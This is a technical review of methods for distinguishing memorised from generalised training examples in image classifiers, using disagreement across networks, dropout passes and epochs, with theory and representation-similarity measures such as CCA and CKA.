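# Telling memorised from generalised examples by disagreement between networks and across training epochs

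## What memorised and generalised examples are, and three ways to get several predictions for one example

A neural network that sorts pictures into classes can get a training picture right in two ways. It may have learned a pattern that many pictures share, such as the outline of a horse, or it may have stored the answer for that one picture. Researchers call the first generalisation and the second memorisation. The network gives the right answer either way, so one correct prediction doesn't show which happened. One proposal for telling them apart is to collect several predictions for the same picture, from separately trained networks or from one network under varying conditions, and to treat disagreement among them as a sign of memorisation.

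### Training a classifier

A classifier takes an input, here usually a small image, and assigns a probability to each class on a fixed list. Its output depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers, often more than a million of them. Training starts from random weights. The training program feeds in a small batch of labelled examples and computes the loss, an error that is large when the classifier gives the label a low probability. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and moves on to the next batch.

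An epoch is one pass through the whole training set, and a training run usually takes tens or hundreds of epochs. A random number generator sets the initial weights and the order of the data, and the seed is the number that starts the generator. Two runs that differ only in their seeds end with different weights. To see whether a network has learned anything that carries over to new cases, researchers test it on held-out data, which are labelled examples they did not use in training.

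Training doesn't check whether the labels are correct. If someone has labelled a photograph of a dog "cat", answering "cat" lowers the loss, so training adjusts the weights to make that answer more likely.

### Random labels, and what networks learn first

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that a network can fit completely random labels. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. With the true labels, a network of the Inception design reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 85.75% on the test images. With random labels, it still reached 100% on the training images but only 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing would give. On ImageNet, with about a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.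 Each image kept the same random label from epoch to epoch, so repeated passes were enough to fit them.

Networks trained on random labels reached nearly zero training error, so a network has room to memorise its entire training set. Even one with a good test score may have memorised some of its training examples. The result also counts against an earlier explanation for the success of very large networks, that they were effectively much simpler than their number of weights suggested. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) sets out, a simple class of models should have had a high training error on random labels.

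In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) found that their networks learned shared patterns before individual wrong labels. They randomised some of the labels in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tracked accuracy through training. Accuracy on held-out data peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training set, then fell as they fitted the wrong labels.

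In another experiment, the same group trained a network 100 times, for one epoch each time, from different random starts. On real data, the network got many examples right in nearly every run or wrong in nearly every run. When the inputs were pure noise, the differences between examples were about what chance would produce. This suggests that real examples differ in how easily a network learns them, and that these differences persist across random starts.

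Much research on noisy labels now assumes "patterns first", and it is common to presume that small-loss examples (those with the lowest current training error) have correct labels. Liu and Lu (2026) found exceptions in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*. They trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113 with some answers falsified, and the networks fitted the false answers slightly earlier than the true ones. They found the same early order on MNIST with a three-layer network. In both cases they computed each update from the whole training set instead of from small batches, and they suggest that each wrong label can then influence the update more than each correct one.

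Fitting the noise spoils what was learned earlier in some networks but not in others. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks on 5,600 correctly labelled images of cats and dogs and 1,400 images of cars with random cat-or-dog labels. Small and shallow networks got worse at cats and dogs as they fitted the cars, but larger, deeper ones reached their best test error after they had fitted every car. A good network can therefore contain both memorised and generalised examples, so we have to determine which kind each example is.

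### Memorisation as a counterfactual

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave what he believed to be the first formal definition of memorising a label. Take a training procedure $A$, a training set $S$, and the example numbered $i$, with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$. Its memorisation score is

$$\text{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\leftarrow A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\leftarrow A(S\setminus i)}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

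The first term is the probability that a network $h$ predicts the example's label when the example is in its training set. The second is the probability when the example is left out and everything else stays the same. Both probabilities account for randomness in training, such as the choice of seed.

Suppose 100 networks train on a set containing a certain photograph, and 98 of them classify it correctly. Another 100 train without it, and 20 get it right. The score is the difference, 0.98 − 0.20 = 0.78. The networks get the photograph right mainly because it was in their training set, so it is a memorised example. If 97 of the second 100 had been right, the score would have been 0.01 and the photograph would have been a generalised example. Feldman mentions 0.5 as a possible cut-off, but memorisation is a matter of degree. An example that networks get wrong whether or not it is in the training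 set also scores about zero, but it is not a generalised example.

The average score over examples and possible training sets equals the expected gap between training accuracy and test accuracy. For the Inception figures above, this gives an average score of roughly 0.14 with true labels and 0.90 with random ones.

The score also depends on the other examples in the training set. If the set holds two nearly identical photographs of an unusual object, leaving one out barely changes the network's prediction for it, because the network still trains on the other. Both photographs get low scores, even though a network trained on neither would fail on both.

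A high score also doesn't mean that anything is wrong with the example. Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as birds of a certain species seen from a certain angle. Many subpopulations are so rare that a training set contains only one example of them. A network can only get that example right by memorising it, and doing so helps it classify other examples from the same subpopulation. But a single example from a useful rare subpopulation looks just like a worthless outlier. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorisation, likewise says that mislabelled examples and useful rare ones are statistically indistinguishable at training time.

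The terms "mislabelled", "rare", "ambiguous" and "memorised" often appear together but mean different things. A mislabelled example has the wrong label. A rare example has few similar examples in the training set, and an ambiguous example is one that a careful person would hesitate to label. Whether an example is memorised depends on what happens when it is left out of the training set, and a mislabelled, rare or ambiguous example may or may not be memorised.

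Computing the score directly means training many networks without the example, then doing the same for every other example. The amount of computation this takes is a major reason to want a signal that needs less.

### Three sources of repeated predictions

The most direct way to get several predictions for one example is to train several networks. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed this in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* as a way to estimate how uncertain a prediction is, with five networks as the default. They trained each network on the full training set and found that random initial weights and a random data order made the networks different enough.

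That last choice matters for memorisation because every network in a usual ensemble has trained on the example and its label, so their disagreement comes only from the seeds. In bagging, an older practice, each network trains on a random sample drawn with replacement, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Any given example would then be missing from the training data of about a third of the networks, and comparing those networks with the rest would come close to measuring the memorisation score itself.

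Dropout can produce several predictions from one trained network, which takes less computation than training several networks. It switches off randomly chosen units of the network at each training step, and engineers normally turn it off once training is over. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, left it on. They passed the same input through the network repeatedly, with different units off each time, and read the spread of the outputs as uncertainty. All the passes share the same weights, so they are much more alike than five networks trained from five seeds. Arpit and colleagues also found that dropout, especially combined with adversarial training, hindered networks from fitting random labels without harming learning on real data better than the other methods they tried for discouraging overfitting. A network trained with dropout may therefore have memorised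 less.

The third source is the predictions from earlier epochs of the same run, which can be saved and compared with the current ones with almost no extra computation. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, studied one form of instability across epochs, the forgetting event, in which an example goes from correctly to incorrectly classified between two successive checks. In their experiment with planted errors, the most forgotten examples were the ones with wrong labels. In the ordinary data, they were pictures with unusual or ambiguous features, so frequent forgetting does not necessarily indicate a wrong label. Comparing early and late epochs also fails to separate unstable examples from those the network learned late, because the predictions differ in both cases.

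*Robust Training with Ensemble Consensus* (Lee and Chung, 2019, presented at ICLR 2020) compares the three sources of predictions and uses them to build a filter for mislabelled examples. Its hypothesis is that predictions for a memorised example should differ between networks, dropout passes or epochs, while predictions for a generalised example should agree. The intuition is that every run finds a shared pattern because many examples support it, whereas only one example supports a memorised label.

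The support Lee and Chung cite for the three methods is uneven. For separate networks, they cite Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), who found in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* that networks trained on true labels become more alike internally than networks trained on random labels. This finding concerns whole networks, so applying it to single examples inside one network is an inference. For earlier epochs, they cite Toneva and colleagues, whose observations do concern single examples. For dropout, they reason by analogy that if separate networks diverge on what they have memorised, predictions there must be uncertain, and dropout is another way to measure uncertainty.

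### Disagreement is not mismatch with the label

Disagreement is variation among the predictions for one example, and one can measure it without knowing the label. Mismatch is a difference between a prediction and the given label. Suppose an ensemble of five networks is trained on data that includes a photograph of a dog labelled "cat". Early in training, if the networks learn general patterns first, all five answer "dog", so they agree with each other but all mismatch the label. Some epochs later, three may answer "cat" while two still answer "dog". At complete fit, when the networks predict every training label, including the wrong ones, all five answer "cat", and there is neither disagreement nor mismatch. By then the same would be true of a correctly labelled dog, at least if one compares only the predicted classes and ignores small differences in probability. Anyone who claims that memorised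 examples show disagreement therefore needs to say at what point in training they do.

Whether networks that memorise disagree also depends on which inputs the predictions are for. Morcos and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with one fixed shuffling of the labels. The networks' final outputs were nearly identical on the training images but not on test images, while networks trained on the true labels had similar outputs on both. Networks that memorise therefore disagree in their outputs on unseen points, but not on the points they memorised. This distinction matters because a memorised example is by definition a training point.

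### Kinds of label noise, and why experimenters plant it

Most tests of the hypothesis use label noise that the experimenter has added. Symmetric noise replaces a label with a random wrong class. Asymmetric noise makes some wrong classes more likely than others. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey of the field, gives the example of a dog, which is more likely to be labelled "cat" than "fish". Experimenters mostly use a strict version, also called pair or pairflip noise, in which all the wrong labels for a class name the same other class. In both symmetric and asymmetric noise, chance alone decides which images of a class get a wrong label.

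In instance-dependent noise, label errors depend on the image itself, as when tired annotators mislabel blurry pictures. Lee and Chung imitated this with "semantic noise". They trained networks on clean data, picked the images on which the networks disagreed most, and gave each image the most likely wrong class according to the networks' predictions. They also used open-set noise, which keeps the label but replaces the image with one from another dataset, so often none of the available classes is right.

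A small change in how labels are randomly corrupted can introduce a pattern that generalises. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, corrupted all the labels in MNIST in two ways. When they drew each new label from all ten digits, test accuracy was 10.1%, about what guessing would give. When they drew it from only the nine wrong digits, accuracy fell to 0.5%, because no label was ever the true class and the networks learned to avoid that class.

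Planted errors are useful because the experimenter knows where they are and can predict their memorisation scores without retraining. If symmetric noise gives an ordinary photograph of a dog the label "ship", nearly all networks trained without that photograph will predict "dog", so the second term of the score is close to zero. When networks trained with the photograph fit their training data completely, the first term is one, so the score is close to one.

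The argument fails in two cases. Before the network has fitted the wrong label, the first term is also near zero, so the example is mislabelled but not yet memorised. Under pairflip noise at a high rate, 40% of dogs may be labelled "cat", so a network trained without one of them will sometimes still predict "cat" for it, which lowers the score.

Testing on planted errors also leaves out rare examples with correct labels, which a network has to memorise too. A signal that picks out every planted error might miss these rare examples completely. Or it might flag them along with the errors, and a filter built on it would then remove the only correct example of its kind from the training data.

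## Theory: why memorised examples should produce disagreement, and when they should not

Disagreement between runs should indicate memorisation because fewer training examples support a memorised answer than a generalised one. Thousands of dog photographs push a network's weights in much the same direction, so a run from any seed should learn what dogs have in common. A single dog photograph labelled "cat" pushes the weights once per epoch, against all the others. A network with more weights than examples can also fit that one label in many ways, so two runs may fit it differently and at different times.

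Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023) provide some evidence for the part about shared patterns in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*. They trained 20 networks on CIFAR-10, each on a random 45,000 of the training images. They defined features as the main directions of variation in each network's last layer and matched them across networks. The more images contained a feature, the more networks had learned it.

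Two networks can memorise the label "cat" in quite different weights and still both predict "cat" for that example, so storing a label differently need not produce disagreement. Differences in when networks fit the label do show in their predictions, but only while some runs have fitted it and others haven't. A simple model lets us calculate when that happens.

### A model with fixed features

Suppose the earlier layers of a network are frozen and turn each image into a list of numbers, its features. Training adjusts only the last layer, which computes a weighted sum of the features. The labels are +1 for "dog" and −1 for "cat", and the sign of the output is the predicted class. Every run uses the same features and reduces the squared error by gradient descent in very small steps.

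Let $f(t)$ be the outputs for all training examples at time $t$, and $y$ their labels. The matrix $K$ records how similar the features of each pair of examples are. The outputs then change at the rate

$$\frac{df}{dt}=-K\,(f(t)-y)$$

An error on one example therefore moves the outputs for similar examples too. With the learning rate absorbed in $t$, the solution is

$$f(t)=y+e^{-Kt}\,(f(0)-y)$$

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) give this formula in a slightly different form in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*. They also prove that a network trained with a small enough learning rate follows the formula ever more closely as its layers get wider, even when all the layers train. In the limit of infinite width, $K$ is the same for every seed, and runs differ only in their starting outputs $f(0)$.

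Write $\bar f(t)$ for the average over seeds. It obeys the same formula, and subtracting it gives each run's deviation from the average:

$$f(t)-\bar f(t)=e^{-Kt}\,(f(0)-\bar f(0))$$

The labels cancel, so flipping any label in the training set does not change the spread across seeds. The spread also shrinks to zero as training continues, provided $K$ is invertible, which means that no example's features are a weighted sum of the other examples' features.

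The labels do affect the average. Two runs predict different classes when their outputs fall on opposite sides of the decision boundary at zero, which is likely only while the average is close to zero compared with the spread. A wrong label can therefore cause disagreement in this model by keeping the average near the boundary for longer.

In this example, two photographs of dogs have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 1 to themselves. Starting outputs are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. The first photograph is labelled "dog", and the table shows what happens to the second under each of two possible labels.

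| Time | Spread across runs | Average output if labelled "dog" | Chance that two runs disagree | Average output if labelled "cat" | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.5% | −0.18 | 39% |
| 3 | 0.19 | 1.00 | under 0.1% | −0.45 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.00 | under 0.1% | −0.86 | under 0.1% |

The spread is the same for both labels. When the labels match, both outputs need to move in the same direction, and the average error shrinks at a rate of 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. When the labels differ, the outputs need to move apart, and the rate is only 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Between times 1 and 3 the runs disagree much more often about the photograph with the wrong label, and by time 10 they agree on it.

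Runs disagree exactly as much about the first photograph, whose label is correct, when its neighbour is labelled "cat". With only these two conflicting labels, the data don't show which is wrong. Adding eight more correctly labelled dogs, equally similar to the rest, makes "dog" the majority label. At time 1, about 89% of runs now answer "dog" for the mislabelled photograph. Its average output crosses zero at about time 2.9. At that point, two runs disagree about it half the time but almost never disagree about the other nine. By time 10, all runs answer "cat" for it. Disagreement identifies the wrong label here, but only around the time when the runs switch from the general pattern to the memorised label.

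A richer model also allows memorisation without any disagreement at the end of training. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies data in which most labels follow a rule and the rest, the "facts", are random. Learners with a fixed similarity function (a kernel) can recall every fact when the penalty on large weights is close to zero. With any penalty above zero, the training problem has exactly one solution, so two runs that reach it give the same output for every input, including the facts that contradict the rule, which the learner could only have memorised.

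### Features that differ between runs

If there is a further link between memorisation and disagreement, it has to come from features that differ between runs. Give run $s$ its own matrix $K_s$, and for simplicity let all outputs start at zero. The outputs are then

$$f_s(t)=y-e^{-K_s t}\,y$$

The labels no longer cancel, because each run approaches them at its own speed. In the two-photograph example, the average gets halfway to matching labels at time 0.39 and halfway to conflicting labels at time 3.5. If these rates varied by 10% between runs, the halfway times would vary by about 0.04 for matching labels and 0.35 for conflicting ones. The runs would therefore fit labels that go against their neighbours at more scattered times, consistent with the informal argument. But this disagreement is also temporary if each run's $K_s$ is invertible, because every run then ends at $y$.

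How much the learned features vary between random starts depends on the network's width. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) reports that the variance of kernels and predictions across random starts falls roughly in proportion to one over the width, and *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) gives the same scaling. Both results are for networks that learn their features, so feature learning alone doesn't guarantee disagreement, because very wide networks can learn nearly the same features from every random start.

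Feature learning can also make runs more alike. *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (2023) shows that it can reduce the variance of the final predictions in two-layer networks, although in deeper networks kernel variance can build up from layer to layer. These results are compatible with the hypothesis but do not establish it, because none of them separates memorised examples from generalised ones.

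### The linear-regression theorem

One theorem connects disagreement with overfitting, which occurs when training error falls while test error rises. In *The Dynamic of Consensus in Deep Networks*, Shwartz, Stern and Weinshall (2022) consider an ensemble of linear regression models, each trained by gradient descent from random starting weights. They prove that if all the models overfit at a given step, agreement among them decreases at that step.

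The appendix to *The Dynamic of Consensus in Deep Networks* sets out four assumptions:

- All models train on the same training set.
- The learning rate $\mu$ is small enough to ignore terms in $\mu^2$.
- The matrix $\Sigma=XX^\top$, built from the training inputs $X$, is invertible, and training has gone on long enough for the influence of the starting weights to be negligible.
- There are enough models for their average weights to match the expected weights.

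Disagreement here means the variance of the models' errors at each test point, added up over the test set. Let $g_i$ be the gradient that model $i$ computes from the training data, and $h_i$ the gradient it would compute from the test data. A step that lowers the training error raises the test error when these two point in broadly opposite directions, so that $g_i\cdot h_i$ is negative. For $Q$ models, the change in disagreement in one step is approximately

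$$-\frac{2\mu}{Q}\sum_{i=1}^{Q} g_i\cdot h_i$$

If every model overfits, every term in the sum is negative and disagreement rises.

This is compatible with the fixed-feature derivation because the theorem is about test points, and the spread on the training points can shrink while the spread elsewhere grows. *United We Stand* (Stern, Shwartz and Weinshall, 2023) later restated the theorem and used it to motivate a method for choosing among predictions on test data.

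The theorem only weakly supports the idea that wrong labels make training runs disagree. In linear regression, the labels add the same term to every model's update, so they cancel in the difference between any two models. Changing the training labels can make the models overfit, but it can't change how much they disagree, even on test data. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that the average model has already finished training, so that the average of the $g_i$ is close to zero. Any remaining overfitting then comes from the remaining effect of the random initialisations.

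The theorem also requires $\Sigma$ to be invertible, which means there must be at least as many training examples as weights. A linear model generally can't fit arbitrary labels when it has more examples than weights. The theorem therefore mostly excludes cases where a network memorises its whole training set.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) covers the opposite case, with more weights than examples and noiseless labels. If the starting weights have standard deviation $\alpha$, the variance across fully trained models at an input $x$ is $\alpha^2\lVert Px\rVert^2$, where $Px$ is the part of $x$ that no combination of training inputs can reproduce. On a training input, $Px$ is zero, so the models agree. Elsewhere, their disagreement depends on the scale of the starting weights and on the inputs, but again not on the labels. Young tested the formula on 256 models,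 each with 60 weights and trained on 20 examples, and its median error was 1.9%.

Networks that learn their features seem to behave differently. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 networks from different starts on CIFAR-10, once with the true labels and once with a single fixed set of random labels. On unseen images, disagreement stayed low with true labels. With random labels, the networks grew more confident and disagreed more as training went on, although they came to agree on the training images. The labels clearly affected disagreement, but this isn't a clean test of the linear theory because the paper compared class probabilities and used a different loss. Also, even when the spread of outputs across networks is unchanged, the networks disagree more about the class if their average output is near a decision boundary.

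Shwartz and colleagues use a hypothesis to connect the theorem to mislabelled examples. Networks tend to memorise wrong labels late, so overfitting may set in when that memorisation dominates training, and falling agreement may then reveal the overfitting. They test this on deep networks, and those experiments support their method much more than the theorem does.

### Disagreement on unseen data and test error

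Disagreement on unseen data is a well-supported way to estimate a network's test error without labels. In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks on the same data from different seeds and counted how often they gave different answers on new images. If each network is wrong on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the images, their disagreement rate can range from 0, when they make identical mistakes, to $2\varepsilon$, when they never err on the same image. The measured rate was close to $\varepsilon$. For networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images that differed only in their starting weights, the average test error was 33.7% and the average disagreement was 30.7%.

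They explain this by calibration. An ensemble is calibrated if its vote shares match the true frequencies: among all the images that 80% of runs call "cat", 80% really are cats. For two classes the proof is short. Take the images that a share $q$ of runs call "cat". Two random runs give different answers with probability

$$q(1-q)+(1-q)q=2q(1-q)$$

By calibration, a share $q$ of these images are cats, and a random run gets each of those wrong with probability $1-q$. The remaining share, $1-q$, are not cats, and a run gets each of those wrong with probability $q$. The error rate is therefore $2q(1-q)$, the same as the disagreement rate. With $q=0.8$, both are 32%. Since the two rates are equal at every value of $q$, they are equal over the whole dataset.

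The main objection is that one can't tell whether an ensemble is calibrated on new data without labels for that data, and with labels one could measure the test error directly. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the approach circular for this reason, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their caveats. Kirsch and Gal also trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration was worse on images where the networks disagreed more, and worse again on images from a different source. So the calibration assumption is least safe where disagreement is high, which is where an estimate of the error would be most useful.

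The equality may not depend on calibration as much as the proof implies. Jiang, Baek and Kolter derive it without assuming calibration, from a model in which most runs learn common features and few learn rare ones. They also used the model to construct datasets on which the equality fails. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for predicting performance on unfamiliar data, compared two image collections and found that agreement ranked networks better on the one where calibration was much worse (a rank correlation of 0.979 against 0.926). This suggests that calibration isn't the whole explanation, although a good ranking is a weaker result than an accurate error estimate.

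Disagreement on unseen data can estimate how much a network has memorised overall, but it does not identify which training examples the network memorised. The average memorisation score equals the gap between training and test accuracy, so for a network that fits its training set completely, the score is roughly the test error, which disagreement estimates. In the CIFAR-10 experiment above, disagreement gives an estimate of about 0.31, against a true figure near 0.34. Disagreement matches test error only on average. Jiang and colleagues report that it exceeds the error on many individual images and falls short of it on many others, and that these differences cancel out.

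If every network in an ensemble has fitted a mislabelled training example, their disagreement on it is zero, even though its memorisation score is usually close to 1. The score compares networks trained with the example to networks trained without it, and this ensemble contains only networks trained with it.

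## Comparing the internal representations of networks trained on true and random labels

Two networks can give the same answer for every training image and still compute it differently. If training runs share what they generalise but not what they memorise, the internal representations of networks that memorise should differ more from one another than those of networks that generalise. Morcos and colleagues tested this by comparing networks layer by layer.

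A layer's representation of an image is the list of numbers its units output for that image. One can't directly compare unit 12 in one network with unit 12 in another, because each training run starts from different random weights. A unit that responds to fur in one network may have no single counterpart in the other, even if the other network detects fur just as well using several units together.

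### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a statistical method from 1936, gets around this problem by comparing weighted sums of units. Feed the same $n$ images through both networks and record each unit's output for each image. This gives two tables, $L_1$ with $a$ rows and $L_2$ with $b$ rows, one row per unit and one column per image. Subtract each row's average, then proceed as follows:

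1. Choose weights $w$ for the units in $L_1$ and $s$ for those in $L_2$ so that the two weighted sums correlate as strongly as possible across the images. Their correlation is
$$\rho=\frac{\langle w^\top L_1,\;s^\top L_2\rangle}{\lVert w^\top L_1\rVert\,\lVert s^\top L_2\rVert}$$
2. Find the next most strongly correlated pair of sums, with the condition that each is uncorrelated with the earlier sum from its own layer.
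3. Repeat until the smaller layer has no directions left. The result is a list of $c=\min(a,b)$ coefficients $\rho_1\ge\rho_2\ge\dots$, each between 0 and 1.

In practice, one calculation gives all the coefficients as the singular values of $\Sigma_{11}^{-1/2}\Sigma_{12}\Sigma_{22}^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma_{11}$ and $\Sigma_{22}$ are the covariances within each layer and $\Sigma_{12}$ is the covariance between the two layers.

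The coefficients stay the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates. Suppose one network has a "fur" unit and an "ears" unit, uncorrelated and equally variable, while the other has units for "fur plus ears" and "fur minus ears". No unit in the first network correlates more strongly than 0.71 with any unit in the second. But half the sum of the second network's units is "fur", and half their difference is "ears", so both coefficients are 1. More generally, replacing $L_1$ with $AL_1$, where $A$ is invertible, does not change the set of available weighted sums. This invariance suits neural networks because the next layer starts by taking weighted sums, and its weights can undo the change.

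An earlier version of the method averaged the coefficients, which treats every direction as equally important. Morcos and colleagues found that many coefficients were still changing long after a network's performance had settled. The directions that stabilised early in training stayed stable, while the least stable ones kept drifting, so they treated the latter as noise. They therefore gave more weight to directions that account for more of the layer's output. If $h_i$ is the $i$-th weighted sum from $L_1$ and $z_j$ is the output of unit $j$, both across all images, then

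$$\tilde\alpha_i=\sum_j|\langle h_i,z_j\rangle|,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\tilde\alpha_i}{\sum_k\tilde\alpha_k},\qquad d=1-\sum_{i=1}^{c}\alpha_i\rho_i$$

For example, if the coefficients are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the plain average gives a distance of 0.5. Weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 reduce the distance to 1 − 0.74 = 0.26, because the direction with the largest weight also has the largest coefficient. The weights come from $L_1$ alone, so swapping the two layers can change the distance.

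### Distances layer by layer

Morcos and colleagues compared their five networks trained on a single shuffling of the CIFAR-10 labels with five trained on the true labels. All ten networks had the same eleven convolutional layers, which slide small pattern detectors called filters across the image, and all reached nearly zero training loss. The researchers averaged each filter's output over all positions in the image. They then used the training images to compute the distance between pairs of networks at each layer, both within each group and across the two groups.

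In the early layers, all pairs were about equally close. Morcos and colleagues suggest that a network needs basic detectors, such as those for edges, whatever the labels are. This is consistent with *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019), in which networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, had similar early layers but different later ones.

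In the later layers, the generalising networks were much closer to each other than the memorising networks were. The memorising networks were as far from each other as from the generalising ones, so learning the same labels had not made them more similar. The distances between generalising networks in these layers were still clearly above zero.

The result depends partly on how distance is measured. Euclidean and cosine distances showed no difference between the groups. Unweighted CCA showed the same broad pattern as the weighted version, but did not show that generalising networks become more alike again in the last two layers.

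Each distance is one number for a whole layer over many images, so it doesn't show which images the networks represent differently. Comparing the two groups also doesn't cleanly separate memorised from generalised examples, because networks trained on true labels memorise some of their training images too, and networks trained on fully random labels have almost no generalised examples to compare with. Applying the result to single examples requires assuming that, when a training set contains both kinds, the networks differ mainly on the memorised ones.

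### Agreement at the output layer

At the output layer, the networks within each group agreed on the training images, but only the generalising networks agreed on the test images. The agreement on training images follows from the nearly zero training loss, which requires every network to give each training label a probability close to 1.

The hidden layers of the memorising networks still differed on those same images, so the signal remains inside the networks even when complete fit hides it in the predictions. Detecting memorisation from the predictions of fully trained networks therefore requires disturbing the networks, changing the inputs or going back to an earlier epoch.

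Attri and Guth compared their networks' predictions after every epoch. When the networks were trained on random labels, their predictions on the training images diverged for a while during memorisation, then converged. Every label in that condition was random, so the experiment can't show whether networks would disagree more on wrong labels than on correct ones in a mixed training set.

The same networks disagreed less on unseen images than they would have if each had confidently picked a class at random. When Attri and Guth replaced the images with random pixels, disagreement on unseen inputs came close to that level. Networks that memorise labels for real photographs therefore still classify new ones somewhat similarly, perhaps because of their shared early features.

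In *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, Gu and Tresp (2019) used an image generator trained on CIFAR-10 to search for pictures that one network assigned most strongly to a given class, then measured how differently a second network classified them. The differences were very small between networks trained on true labels, even networks of different sizes and designs, but large between networks trained on random labels, even when only their seeds differed. Similarity fell gradually as Gu and Tresp randomised a larger share of the labels.

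Gu and Tresp conclude that networks have "One way to Learn" and "N ways to Memorize". The other experiments are consistent with "N ways to Memorize", at least for inputs outside the training set. But "One way to Learn" overstates how similar the networks are internally, since Morcos and colleagues found clear differences between the later layers of networks trained on true labels.

### Width, test accuracy and learning rate

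Networks' internal representations can also differ for reasons unrelated to wrong labels. Morcos and colleagues trained groups of five networks at 13 widths, from a quarter to seven times the standard number of filters, all with true labels. Wider networks had more similar representations and were more accurate on test images. Across pairs of networks, the correlation between representational distance and test accuracy was −0.96. They computed this distance on training images and suggested that it might predict test accuracy without held-out data.

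The comparison of widths could be misleading. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that many similarity scores rise with the ratio of units to images, even when the two representations are unrelated. Morcos and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using 128 randomly chosen filters from the final layer in every comparison. As width increased, the distance fell from about 0.47 to 0.28 in trained networks but only from about 0.67 to 0.63 in untrained ones, so most of the effect came from training.

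A more serious problem is that width affects both accuracy and similarity. Wider networks may be more accurate for one reason and more similar to each other for another, so the correlation doesn't show that, at a fixed width, networks that resemble each other more also generalise better.

In some settings the two come apart. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, derive the similarity between the hidden layers of two-layer linear networks, each trained on its own noisy sample. Let $r$ be the signal-to-noise ratio and $\alpha$ the number of training examples divided by the number of input features. Under some simplifying assumptions, the correlation between what the two networks learn is

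$$\rho^*=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\alpha r}{r+1/(1-\alpha)} & \text{if }\alpha<1\\[2ex]\dfrac{r}{r+1/(\alpha-1)} & \text{if }\alpha>1\end{cases}$$

With $r=10$, the correlation falls from 0.42 at $\alpha=0.5$ to zero as $\alpha$ approaches 1, where the network can only just fit its training set, then rises to 0.91 at $\alpha=2$. Less noise always makes the networks more alike, whereas adding data can have the opposite effect. Umar and Laio found the same pattern in nonlinear networks and on real data. In all these settings, networks that generalised better didn't necessarily have more similar representations.

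Their results support a link between noisy labels and divergence, because in classification more label noise had the same effect as a lower signal-to-noise ratio. But each of their networks had its own training data with its own noise, so some of the divergence comes from differences in the data that an ensemble trained on one shared dataset wouldn't have.

Learning rate, the size of each training step, also affects the distance between networks' internal representations. Morcos and colleagues compared the eighth layer in 200 networks of the same design, trained on true labels with different random starts and learning rates. The networks fell into five clusters that corresponded to their learning rates, and one cluster was very different from the other four. All the networks had similar training loss, and many had similar test accuracy. Grouping them by how well they tolerate the removal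 of units gives nearly the same clusters. So a large distance between two networks isn't enough to conclude that one has memorised more than the other.

### Objections to the distance measure

Kornblith and colleagues object to the invariance that makes CCA attractive. If a layer has at least as many units as there are images in the comparison, and the units' outputs are varied enough, weighted sums of the units can reproduce any pattern of values across the images. CCA therefore finds a perfect match between any two such layers, however different they are. They prove that every measure with this invariance has the same problem. Their objection has little force against the random-label experiment, where no layer had more than 512 filters and the training set had 50,000 images.

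Projection weighting also loses part of the invariance. Unlike the coefficients $\rho_i$, the weights depend on the choice of coordinates because they come from the outputs of individual units.

Kornblith and colleagues' practical test is more damaging. They trained ten networks of the same design from different starts and asked whether each layer's closest match in another network was the layer at the same depth. Projection-weighted CCA picked the right layer 11.1% of the time, about as often as guessing. Their own measure, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), did so 99.3% of the time. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the two layers' centred outputs, with one row per image, it is

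$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. This is equivalent to working out how similar every pair of images is within each network and then comparing the two sets of similarities. Directions in which the outputs vary a lot count for more.

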